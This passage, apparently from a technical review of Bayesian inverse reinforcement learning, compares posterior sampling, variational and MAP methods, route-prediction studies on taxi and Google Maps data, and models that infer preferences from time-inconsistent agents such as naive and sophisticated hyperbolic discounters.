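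ValueWalk can also handle continuous states by sampling the parameters of a small neural network that computes Q-values. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, this took between 2 and 19 hours.

### Fitting an approximate posterior

Variational inference is faster because it replaces sampling with optimization. The observer picks a family of simple distributions, such as normal distributions, and looks for the member q that maximizes

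(average log-likelihood of the record under q) − (KL divergence of q from the prior)

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term moves q towards rewards that explain the choices, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

The average in the first term still seems to require solving the MDP for every reward function that q might produce. Chan and van der Schaar avoid this with AVRIL, which learns a single set of Q-values alongside q. A penalty with weight λ keeps the two consistent by making the rewards implied by the Q-values likely under q. AVRIL needs no model of the environment, and Chan and van der Schaar applied it to real medical data, where testing policies on patients would be unethical. AVRIL took one to five minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours.

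But the single set of Q-values removes much of the uncertainty that the posterior should represent. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) compared AVRIL with ValueWalk on 100 random grids of 64 states, each with five short demonstrations. ValueWalk's 90% intervals contained the true reward 89% of the time, and AVRIL's 52%. On a smaller grid, AVRIL's result depended almost entirely on λ. At 0.1 it returned the prior, unchanged by the data, and at 0.5 its posterior had almost no uncertainty about the reward in eight of the nine states.

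Their own method, QVIRL, fits a normal distribution to the Q-values, including the correlations between them, and derives the rewards from that distribution. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 the best possible one, policies based on the average reward scored 75 with ValueWalk, 71 with QVIRL and −22 with AVRIL. QVIRL took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, except on two Atari games that it learned from raw pixels. On those games it came close to IQ-Learn, a leading method that gives no posterior, scoring 19.7 against 20.0 on Pong and 701 against 740 on Space Invaders.

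These comparisons come from a group with a rival method, but the group gave AVRIL knowledge of the environment and chose the λ that brought it closest to ValueWalk's posterior. AVRIL's design also makes the cause of its overconfidence clear. QVIRL uses a normal distribution, which can't reproduce a skewed posterior, and its worst-case estimates were less accurate than its averages.

### Several demonstrators

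All these methods assume that the recorded choices came from one person. If the observer pools trips by a commuter who hates tolls with trips by one who hates delays, the estimated weights may describe neither commuter.

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) infer the groups and their weights together. Gibbs sampling updates one set of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. In each sweep, their sampler first assigns every demonstration to a group, favouring large groups and groups whose weights explain the demonstration well. It may also open a new group, so the observer needn't know the number of groups in advance. Then it updates each group's weights with a Metropolis step.

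They tested the sampler on 20 simulated demonstrations, half by agents who liked red objects and disliked blue ones and half by agents with the opposite tastes. After 500 sweeps, which took just over two minutes, it had sorted all 20 correctly. It did much worse at recovering the weights. With true and estimated weights both scaled to length 1, the average distance between them was 1.36, close to the 1.41 between vectors at right angles. One likely reason is that the grid contained no blue objects, so the agents could not show how much they liked or disliked blue.

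The sampler's results also show why one run is not enough. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting, single runs on the two-group problem scored 0.80 after 100 sweeps, 0.46 after 300 and 1.00 after 500. With three groups, the sampler found the right number of groups but scored only 0.48 to 0.58, because the groups behaved too similarly.

Splitting the demonstrations among eight processors made the sampler 4.8 times faster, but the score fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor updated its own copy of the weights, and when the program merged the results it treated slightly different copies as different groups. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose letting a single process update the weights, which should fix the problem, though they haven't tested it.

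### Choosing the next demonstration

If the observer can ask for more data, the posterior shows what to ask for. Here are the three points on the commuter's ridge again, with the share of mornings on which each predicts that she takes the toll road:

| Value of a minute | Toll of $2 | Toll of $4 | Toll of $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.62 | 72% | 70% | 68% |
| $0.56 | 87% | 70% | 44% |
| $0.44 | 99.6% | 70% | 2% |
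| Expected information gain | 0.07 | 0 | 0.19 |

Another morning at $4 would not help the observer tell which point is right, because all three predict the same thing. A morning at $6 would help most, because the predictions differ most there. The last row shows how much they differ at each price, calculated as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the three predictions, with each point weighted equally.

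Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same measure to choose the state from which an expert should start the next demonstration. An older rule, by Kweon and colleagues, uses only how unpredictable the expert's actions are. It favors observing the commuter at $4 over $2 because her choice at $4 is harder to predict, even though there is nothing to learn from it. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" state that the agent can never leave, where all actions are equally good and the expert therefore picks at random. The older rule selected the jail every time, so the demonstrations provided no useful information. The information measure led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 trials.

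An observer who mainly wants a good policy doesn't need to know every reward. For this purpose they designed a second rule, PAC-EIG, to gather information about where the current policy might be making serious mistakes. They prove that it eventually yields a policy that is probably close to optimal, even when the expert makes softmax errors. The bound on the number of demonstrations is extremely loose. For their grid of 100 states it is about nine trillion, whereas a version of the rule that gives more weight to frequently visited states needed about 50 single-action demonstrations. The proof is more useful for showing that the rule can't get stuck as the older one did than for estimating how many demonstrations it needs.

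Choosing queries this way requires a posterior with realistic uncertainty. In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues tried AVRIL but found its uncertainty estimates unreliable, so they used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead. Sampling with these methods took 5 seconds to 5 minutes per query. In the 2026 experiments, AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 queries, while QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk.

The posterior also helps an observer who must act before more data arrive. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the highest average value over the posterior is the optimal policy for the average reward, because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards. That policy can be risky when the uncertainty is large. In a small example from the QVIRL paper, a robot can reach its goal quickly by crossing a tile with an unknown reward, or take a detour. Under the average reward, the shortcut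 has a Q-value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2. If the robot plans with each reward set two standard deviations below its average, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7 and the robot takes the detour.

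## A single best estimate: MAP inference, taxi routes and Google Maps

Sampling a posterior can take hours, and some applications, such as a route planner, need only one set of weights. An observer can then search directly for the MAP estimate, the weights that maximize

log-likelihood of the choices + log-prior of the weights

The search starts from a guess and keeps moving the weights in the direction in which this sum rises fastest.

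### What a single estimate hides

In the earlier example, the commuter took the toll road on seven of ten mornings at a $4 toll. Suppose the scaled weights βw_t and βw_c have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, the log prior is minus half the sum of the squared weights, so among weights that explain the choices equally well, MAP inference favours the smallest.

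All pairs on the ridge 10βw_t − 4βw_c = 0.85 fit equally well, so the MAP estimate is close to the point on the ridge nearest to zero, about 0.07 for minutes and −0.03 for dollars. A negative cost weight means the commuter likes paying. The estimate falls there because disliking delay and liking tolls both make the toll road more attractive, and a little of each requires smaller weights than a dislike of delay alone.

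The full posterior gives a different picture:

| The commuter | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| Dislikes delays and dislikes paying | 48% |
| Likes delays and likes paying | 41% |
| Dislikes delays and likes paying | 10% |
| Likes delays and dislikes paying | under 1% |

The probability that she dislikes paying is about 49%, so the sign of the cost weight is unknown. The MAP estimate falls in a combination that has only a 10% chance of being right, because the posterior is highest there but the region is narrow.

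Requiring both weights to be non-negative would change the estimate to 0.08 for minutes and 0 for dollars. The commuter would then seem not to care about money at all, a conclusion that is no better supported.

Adding the ten mornings at a second price, $2, corrects the estimate. She took the toll road on nine of them, and the MAP weights become 0.28 per minute and 0.47 per dollar, so a minute is worth 61 cents to her. Without the prior, the estimate from the same choices was 53 cents. The probability that she dislikes paying rises to 84%, and it would exceed 99% with 100 mornings at each toll and the same percentages of toll-road trips.

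### A chooser who never errs

Now suppose the commuter takes the toll road on all ten mornings at $4 and on none of ten mornings at $8. Any value of a minute between 40 and 80 cents is consistent with these choices. At 60 cents, the softmax rule gives all 20 choices together a probability of 8% if βw_c is 1, 70% if it is 2 and 99.9% if it is 5. The probability keeps rising towards 100% as βw_c grows but never reaches it, so the maximum-likelihood weights are infinite. A numerical search for them would return whatever weights it had reached when it stopped.

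A prior stops the growth because, beyond some point, increasing the weights lowers the prior probability by a larger factor than it raises the likelihood. The MAP weights are 0.88 and 1.47 with a prior standard deviation of 1, and 2.02 and 3.39 with a standard deviation of 10. The value of a minute is 59 cents in one case and 60 in the other, so the prior hardly affects the ratio of the weights here but largely determines their scale.

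In *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2015) estimated β along with the rewards and gave it its own prior. When their simulated experts made no mistakes, the estimate of β rose far above the usual setting of 1, and the resulting policies were better than those from a fixed β.

### Slopes and kinks

For sequential decisions, the search also requires calculating how Q-values change with the rewards. Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim derived this for the hard Q-values of Bayesian IRL in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011). They showed that each combination of rewards belongs to a region in which one policy is optimal, and that the optimal Q-values are linear in the rewards within each region. The slope for each reward is the expected number of times the agent collects it, with later occasions discounted.

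The slope jumps at the boundary between two regions. Suppose the commuter drives to work 20 times a month and can either buy the $60 pass or lose 200 minutes on the free road. If a minute is worth less than 30 cents to her, she takes the free road, and each increase of 1 in w_t lowers her best attainable utility by 200. Above 30 cents, she buys the pass and avoids the delay, so further increases don't change her utility. At exactly 30 cents, her best attainable utility has a kink and therefore no single slope.

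Choi and Kim prove that kinks occur only on such boundaries, so the Q-values are differentiable almost everywhere. If the search lands on a boundary, it can use the slope from either side. Soft Q-values have no kinks because the log-sum formula smooths them out.

The search can still stop at a local peak of the posterior. To avoid solving the MDP again at every step, Choi and Kim stored the policies they had found and checked whether one was still optimal for the new rewards. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

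### The peak or the average?

Ramachandran and Amir had used the posterior mean, but Choi and Kim prefer the MAP estimate. Their example is a chain of five states with rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns it to the first state. The optimal policy is always to try to move right. The observer sees this action in every state and needs to infer only the first and last rewards.

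Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, an agent that maximized the posterior mean reward would choose the wrong action in the first state. With a uniform prior, it would choose the wrong action in the first two states. The MAP rewards give the right policy under both priors. The posterior mean leads to these errors because it includes reward functions under which the observed actions would be mistakes.

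However, the demonstrator in this example made no mistakes, while the softmax likelihood allowed for them. If β were high enough to rule mistakes out, the posterior would contain only rewards that make the observed policy optimal. These rewards form a convex set (any average of them is also in the set), so the mean would give the right policy too. The mean therefore fails here partly because the likelihood assumes too much noise.

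Choi and Kim also compared MAP with the posterior mean on grids of 576 and 1,024 states, using ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. MAP did better with a normal prior, the distribution from which they had drawn the true weights. With 36 weights, for instance, the MAP policy fell short of the best possible value by 0.16 and the posterior mean's policy by 2.21, although the gap was much smaller on larger problems. With a uniform prior, the MAP weights were further from the truth in all four comparisons, and the MAP policy was worse in one. The results therefore support Choi and Kim's claim that MAP was consistently better under the same prior and likelihood only when that prior was normal. The choice of prior affected the accuracy of the weights more than the choice between MAP and the posterior mean.

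In a simulated car race, the expert's weights were 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for driving fast. Both methods overestimated the weight on driving fast, at 0.29 for MAP and 0.32 for the mean. The mean's slightly higher estimate led its policy to spend more time driving fast around the track, so it took 33 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 25 for the MAP policy and 20 for the expert.

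### Older methods as MAP estimates

Several IRL methods that make no mention of Bayesian statistics also maximize a score for fitting the record, sometimes with a penalty on large rewards. Choi and Kim treat the exponential of the score as a likelihood and the penalty as a prior, which turns each method into a MAP estimator:

| Method | Score to maximize | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled paths | Demonstrator's value minus the best possible value | Uniform |
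| Maximum margin planning, without its margin term | The same difference, or a squared penalty on it | Normal |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | Learned policy's smallest advantage over the demonstrator on any feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between predicted and observed action probabilities | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Log-probability of the observed paths | Uniform |

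Rawat and Rust add that Ramachandran and Amir had already matched Ng and Russell's margin method to a Laplace prior.

The equivalence helps clarify what each method assumes, but most of these scores are not the logarithm of a real choice probability. In the first row, for example, rewards of zero everywhere make both values zero, and other rewards can score higher only through sampling noise. A uniform prior does not rule out this useless answer. Maximum entropy IRL is different because its score comes from an explicit model of how people choose.

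### Matching the totals

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the feature totals in a record, such as miles of highway and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce the same totals. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the totals. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

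P(route) = exp(reward of the route) / (sum of exp(reward) over all routes)

This is the softmax rule applied to whole routes, with β absorbed into the weights. Finding the weights that match the totals is the same as maximizing the likelihood. The logarithm of the formula is the route's reward minus the logarithm of the denominator, and the slope of that second term is the model's average feature total. The slope of the log-likelihood for each reward weight is therefore

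observed feature total − predicted feature total

For cost weights, the sign is reversed. Over ten mornings at $4, the commuter spent 330 minutes and $28. Scaled weights of 0.3 on time and 0.5 on money predict 327 minutes and $29.24. She used more time and less money than predicted, so the search lowers the weight on time and raises the weight on money.

The same formula explains why the estimated weights grow without limit when the chooser never errs. Softmax with finite weights always predicts a few mistakes, so its totals never quite match the chooser's. A normal prior lets the search stop at finite weights, while a small mismatch remains. Ziebart and colleagues also cite a result by Dudík and Schapire for totals that are uncertain because the sample is small. It shows that allowing a limited mismatch in each total is equivalent to penalizing the absolute values of the weights, which gives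 the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior.

When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 method uses an approximation that overweights lucky outcomes. Suppose a driver can take a road worth 0 or a risky road that turns out to be worth 2 or −2 with equal probability. The approximation averages exp(2) and exp(−2) and predicts that she takes the risky road 79% of the time, although both roads have the same average value. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected this by letting each action depend only on what the agent has already seen. The corrected method averages the values before taking exponentials and predicts 50%.

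### Whole routes or one turn at a time

Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. Bayesian IRL with hard Q-values instead applies softmax at each junction. At A, the driver has two equally good roads and takes each half the time. The shared stretch later splits into two equally good roads, so the route probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. On the way back, all three roads start at B, so this model gives each route one third.

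Ziebart and colleagues object that the turn-by-turn model can give equally good routes different probabilities, and that the best route may not be the most probable. Soft Q-values remove the discrepancy by raising the value of the shared stretch by log 2, because it leads to two good routes. Two thirds of drivers then take it.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the roads. If the two routes that share a stretch are nearly identical, they are like the toll company's duplicate road, and a prediction of 50%, 25% and 25% is more sensible.

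### Taxis in Pittsburgh and San Francisco

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS units had recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks, which the researchers divided into about 13,000 trips on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The model had 22 features describing road types, speeds, lanes and turns. After removing short, circular and noisy trips, the researchers fitted the weights to a fifth of the remainder and predicted the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points:

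| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn softmax, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model also gave a typical withheld trip nearly three times the probability that the turn-by-turn model did. To make the weights readable, the researchers converted them to seconds by fixing the speed of interstate driving at 65 miles an hour. On that scale, each additional road segment was equivalent to 1.4 seconds of driving, whatever its length. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), also used taxi data to predict a driver's next turn and destination.

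The ranking was different in Choi and Kim's 2015 study of 1,861 trips by 20 taxis in San Francisco. Their turn-by-turn MAP methods predicted the routes better than maximum entropy did, and so did a simple rule that set the weights by counting how often each feature appeared in the training trips. Choi and Kim attribute the rule's success to the small number of features and the deterministic road network.

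Other researchers extended maximum entropy IRL to problems without a ready-made map. Rawat and Rust describe guided cost learning (2016), which replaced the weighted features with a neural network and used sampled paths to estimate the model's side of the comparison with the demonstrator's behavior. Adversarial IRL (2018) trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from the learner's. The classifier has separate terms for the reward and for a shaping potential, the bonus that cancels out over time. This separation is exact only if each action has a certain outcome and the reward depends on the state alone.

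### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) returned to explicit planning on a known network, but at a far larger scale, with 110 million trips on a worldwide network of about 200 million states. The reward combined a separate weight for every road segment with a neural network that used features such as predicted travel time and road type. The model had 360 million parameters, and training it took a total of 1.4 years of processor time, spread over many graphics processors.

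A penalty on absolute size kept the segment weights small, as a Laplace prior would. Some of these weights corrected errors in the map, so they can't all be read as drivers' utility weights. In Nottingham, the map marked a popular road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the error.

The researchers compared several methods in nine metropolitan areas, using the same large reward model for all except the hand-tuned one. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route:

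| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Margin-based method, no random choice | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Turn-by-turn MAP | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| RHIP | 50.3% | 55.6% |

RHIP, the researchers' own method, assumes that drivers weigh all routes over the next few road segments and then follow the single best route to the destination. It becomes the turn-by-turn model if drivers look one step ahead, and maximum entropy if they look ahead without limit. RHIP worked best with ten steps, and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Its lead in accuracy is slight, and the researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.122). The reward model mattered far more, since RHIP with a simple linear reward matched only 45.5% of car routes. Worldwide, the full system raised the share of car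 routes matched from 42.8% to 49.6%.

A model can predict routes well and still assign them poor probabilities. RHIP matched 49.3% of car routes with segment weights but no neural network, and 46.3% with the network alone, but the version without the network gave the drivers' actual routes far lower probabilities. The best route depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so a route planner can work well with weights whose scale is badly wrong.

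The researchers acknowledge that the model will have learned some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want, because it learned from imperfect trips. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so their routes probably reflect Google's earlier suggestions as well as the drivers' preferences.

In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described this as the largest published application of IRL. More recent work on route choice has focused on differences between drivers and situations. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of the field, lists a 2023 model by Zhao and Liang whose rewards vary with the trip's context, and a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues for planning the routes that individual drivers prefer.

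## The walker and the donut shop: telling a biased agent from an unbiased one

The commuters and taxi drivers in the earlier examples made only random errors, if any. An observer who allows only for random errors will be misled by someone who errs in the same direction every time, no matter how many choices the observer sees. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and then misses it. An observer who assumes her errors are random can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

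Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build particular biases into the model of the chooser and infer them together with the utilities. In their main example, Alice sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and ends up eating there, even though another branch of the same chain was closer to her starting point. If she wanted a donut, she should have gone to the closer branch, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

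### Hyperbolic discounting

Someone who discounts by a constant factor γ (an exponential discounter) never changes her mind about two future rewards merely because both come closer. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward at delay d has its value multiplied by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k measures how strongly the person discounts. Take k = 1 with delays in days, a steep rate that keeps the arithmetic simple:

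| Choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 today or $110 tomorrow | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 |

She takes the $100 today, but when the same choice is a month away, she would rather wait the extra day. Her preference changes when the $100 is nine days away, because both payments are then worth 10 to her. On the thirtieth day she faces the first choice in the table and takes the $100, abandoning her plan to wait. This is called time inconsistency, and no value of γ can produce it.

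### Naive and sophisticated planners

A time-inconsistent person may or may not know that she will change her mind. Evans and colleagues write the expected utility of action a in state s, at delay d, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + (the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1))

The softmax rule turns these utilities into choice probabilities, P(a | s, d), where d is 0 whenever she acts. Naive and sophisticated planners differ in how they predict the next action, a′. A naive planner draws it from P(a′ | s′, d + 1), as though her future self will weigh the options as she does now. A sophisticated planner draws it from P(a′ | s′, 0), which is how she will choose when she gets there.

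Suppose a donut is worth 5 to the walker and a café meal is worth 12, with k = 1 per step. The nearer donut shop is 4 steps away, the farther one is 5 and the café is 8. The routes to the farther donut shop and the café are the same until a turning one step before that shop.

| Where she stands | Nearer donut shop | Farther donut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 12/9 = 1.33 |
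| At the turning | behind her | 5/2 = 2.50 | 12/5 = 2.40 |

A naive planner sets out for the café and gives in to the donut shop at the turning, as Alice did. A sophisticated planner, whom Evans and colleagues call Beth, foresees that she would give in, so the direct road is worth only 0.83 to her. If a 10-step detour to the café avoids both donut shops, it is worth 12/11 = 1.09, and she takes it. Without the detour, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, although the café meal is worth more than twice as much to her.

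With a donut worth 5, Alice's walk occurs only if the café is worth between 9 and 12.5, and Beth's only if it is worth between 11 and 12.5. If the café were worth more, both would walk directly to it and resist the donuts. If it were worth less, both would go to the nearer donut shop.

### Inference on a grid

The observer sees only the path and has to infer the utility of each restaurant, the walker's beliefs about which ones are open, her type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), k and β. Evans and colleagues give each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range, divide the range into a grid and try every combination. Ten values for each of two utilities, one belief, k and β would give 100,000 combinations for each type of biased planner, or 200,000 for the two types together.

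The program computes each candidate's posterior probability from the steps the walker took. The observer then adds up the posterior probabilities of all the candidates who prefer the café to find the probability that the walker does. The answer is exact on the grid, and there is no chain to check for convergence, but each additional unknown with ten values makes the computation take ten times as long.

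The method works because the grid contains so few kinds of planner. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that, without any restriction on the planner, we cannot separate a person's values from her irrationality by observing her behaviour.

### Four explanations for one walk

Even this small set of planners allows several explanations for each path:

| Explanation | Alice: ends up at the farther donut shop | Beth: takes the long way to the café |
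|---|---|---|
| Temptation | She is naive and gave in | She is sophisticated and avoided the donuts |
| False belief | She didn't know the nearer branch was open | She was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed |
| Preference | She likes the farther branch better | She enjoys a long walk |
| Noise | She chose carelessly | She chose carelessly |

The explanations imply different utilities. If Beth firmly believed that the noodle shop was open, she must like noodles, because otherwise she wouldn't have gone that way. If she thought it was closed, we can't infer from her walk how much she likes them.

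Whether an observer attributes Alice's choice of a donut to temptation or noise depends largely on the observer's prior on β. Suppose earlier walks have shown that the café is worth 12 to Alice and a donut 5. At the turning, a walker who doesn't discount takes the donut 33% of the time if β is 0.1, but only 0.09% of the time if β is 1. A naive walker with k = 1 takes it 50% and 52% of the time, respectively. If an observer considers both types of walker and both values of β equally likely, then after seeing Alice take the donut once, the observer will assign a 76% probability to her being naive. If the observer instead gives the lower β a prior probability of 5%, that probability rises to 97%.

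In a related example from a talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues consider someone who promises to comment on a friend's draft and then puts it off for seven days. The work has a utility of −1 and brings a benefit of R on each remaining day. An unbiased planner would do it if R were above about 0.17, so an observer who assumes no bias infers that R is low and the noise is high. An observer who allows for naive discounting infers a higher R, because discounting can also explain the delay.

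### Donuts two times in three

In a third example, the observer sees the same person on three walks. She eats donuts on two and takes Beth's detour to the café on the third. Using a model without time inconsistency, the observer infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise, which makes predictions of her next choice very uncertain. Using the full model, the observer assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. The detour is stronger evidence than either donut because someone who preferred donuts would have had little reason to take it, while someone who prefers the café may still eat donuts when she can't avoid passing the donut shop.

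Still, a probability of 0.59 is odds of only 1.4 to 1. A prior that made high noise less likely would have given a higher probability from the same three walks.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew which restaurants were open. They also saw two earlier walks, which suggested that the walker preferred the café. They then rated four explanations for Alice's or Beth's path. The top-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.

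In the second experiment, people saw no earlier walks and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice and 40 for Beth. False beliefs and simple preferences were now more common explanations than temptation. The model scored the same three explanations highest and also ranked temptation below the other two, because even a naive or sophisticated planner takes these paths only for a narrow range of utilities.

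The third experiment showed 50 people the three walks, and 54% concluded that the walker preferred the café. The paper gives a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but if each person gave one yes-or-no answer, the margin should be about 14. Either way, the result is compatible with an even split. Its closeness to the model's 59% is also weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because 54% is a share of people and 59% is a degree of confidence. People could split almost evenly even if each of them were certain of their answer.

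The agreement between model and judges is good evidence that people explain behaviour by temptation and false beliefs as well as by preferences. It can't show that the inferred preferences are correct, because the walkers were imaginary and had no true preferences to check against. If people tend to see temptation where there is none, a model that agrees with them will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgment.

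### Changed plans, delays and commitments

To detect bias in real people, an observer could offer the $100 and $110 at several delays. But someone who takes $100 today and would wait for the $110 when both payments are a month away may just need money today, so the observer should also repeat the question about next month's payments when the thirtieth day arrives. The experiments in Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) distinguish a preference that depends on the delay from one that changes as the date approaches. At least half of his subjects were time consistent, so an observer shouldn't assume that everyone has Alice's problem.

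Even a change of plan doesn't prove bias. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only 20% did when allowed to choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that time-consistent people could do the same. Suppose there is an 80% chance that on the day a person will prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility, and a 20% chance that she will prefer the healthy one by 5 because she has eaten too much. In advance, the unhealthy snack is worse by 0.2 on average, so she chooses the healthy one. On the day, she knows which case holds, and 80% of the time she switches. They prove that for a broad class of preferences, only a reversal that happens every time rules out time consistency, and researchers rarely observe one.

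The size of a bias is just as hard to determine. Economists often replace the hyperbola with a simpler rule, which multiplies all future utility by an extra factor b. An agent with b = 1 has no bias, and smaller values mean a stronger pull towards the present. Strack and Taubinsky consider people who plan to split a task equally between two days but then do 45% of it, on average, on the first. For these people, b could be anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on when they learn how hard each day will be and how quickly effort becomes tiring.

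The same problem arises with procrastination. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that if an observer sees only the times at which people finish a task, and knows nothing about how its costs vary from day to day, the data fit any b. A person who finishes just before the deadline may be biased, or may have been waiting for an easier day. In their example, an observer who assumes the wrong distribution of daily costs estimates b at between 0.56 and 0.82 for a person with no bias. As with the gambles, the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the noise.

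Commitments can also be evidence of bias. Beth walks two extra steps to avoid a choice, which makes little sense for someone who trusts her future self. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, consider this kind of evidence more promising than the usual approach, which looks for circumstances that affect future payoffs but not present ones. In principle, that approach can usually identify both b and the ordinary discount factor, but real data determine only their product with any precision. However, a naive person won't give up anything to make a commitment, however biased she is, and Strack and Taubinsky find that adding data on commitments to a record of changed plans doesn't solve the problem they describe.

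Strack and Taubinsky show, however, in the version of their paper published in 2026, that an observer can identify time inconsistency when people's choices reveal what each option is worth in a stable unit, such as money. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, asked people how much typing they would do at various wages, on the same day or a later one, and what they expected to choose when the later day came. The 115 people who finished the study chose on average 4.17 more tasks for future days than for the present day, but predicted a difference of only 3.09. The estimates of b for effort were between 0.70 and 0.79, but people behaved as though they expected it to be between 0.80 and 0.88. Most of them were therefore neither fully naive nor fully sophisticated. The researchers found no significant bias on average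 for money, so an estimate of b from one kind of choice may not apply to another.

### What remains hidden when the bias is known

Suppose an observer knows exactly how a person discounts and has an endless record of her choices. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the observer may still be unable to infer her rewards precisely enough to tell what would be best for her in the long run.

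Their example is a gym membership that costs 1 unit of utility. Exercising costs 16 at the next step and yields 30 at the step after that. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before joining. Once a person has joined and it is time to exercise, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins. Skalse and Abate add a resolute type, who joins and exercises because she sticks to her original plan. With exponential discounting, all three would act alike.

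Now suppose that exercise has a cost of only 1 and no benefit. For a sophisticated person, exercising after joining is again worth −1, and joining and then going home is still worth −1. If she chooses by softmax with β = 1, she joins 27% of the time and, once a member, exercises 27% of the time under both sets of rewards. But an adviser who counted all costs and benefits equally would value joining and exercising at 13 under the first set and −2 under the second, so an observer who sees only her choices can't tell whether to encourage her.

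A naive person's choices would reveal more in this case. She would join 73% of the time under the first set of rewards, because she expects to exercise, and 27% of the time under the second. But Skalse and Abate prove that the problem arises for all three types in tasks of limited length where actions affect what happens next. For any set of rewards, another set produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away.

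The proof concerns a single environment, and changing the delays can help. Suppose the observer can vary how soon the benefit of exercise arrives, and can measure what exercising is worth to a member by paying her until she is indifferent. Compare the original person with an exponential discounter who has γ = 0.5, a cost of 11 and a benefit of 20:

| Steps until the benefit | Exercise is worth, hyperbolic | Exercise is worth, exponential |
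|---|---|---|
| 3 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| 2 | −6 | −6 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 14 | 9 |

Two delays are enough to rule out the person who gets no benefit, because exercise is worth −1 to her at any delay. Telling hyperbolic from exponential discounting takes four delays, because the observer can fit any three of these numbers with either model by adjusting the cost, the benefit and the discount rate.

### Unknown planning horizons

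People may also differ in patience without being inconsistent. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behavior under the same reward but two different discount factors can identify the reward, but they assumed the observer knows both factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and studies several experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors.

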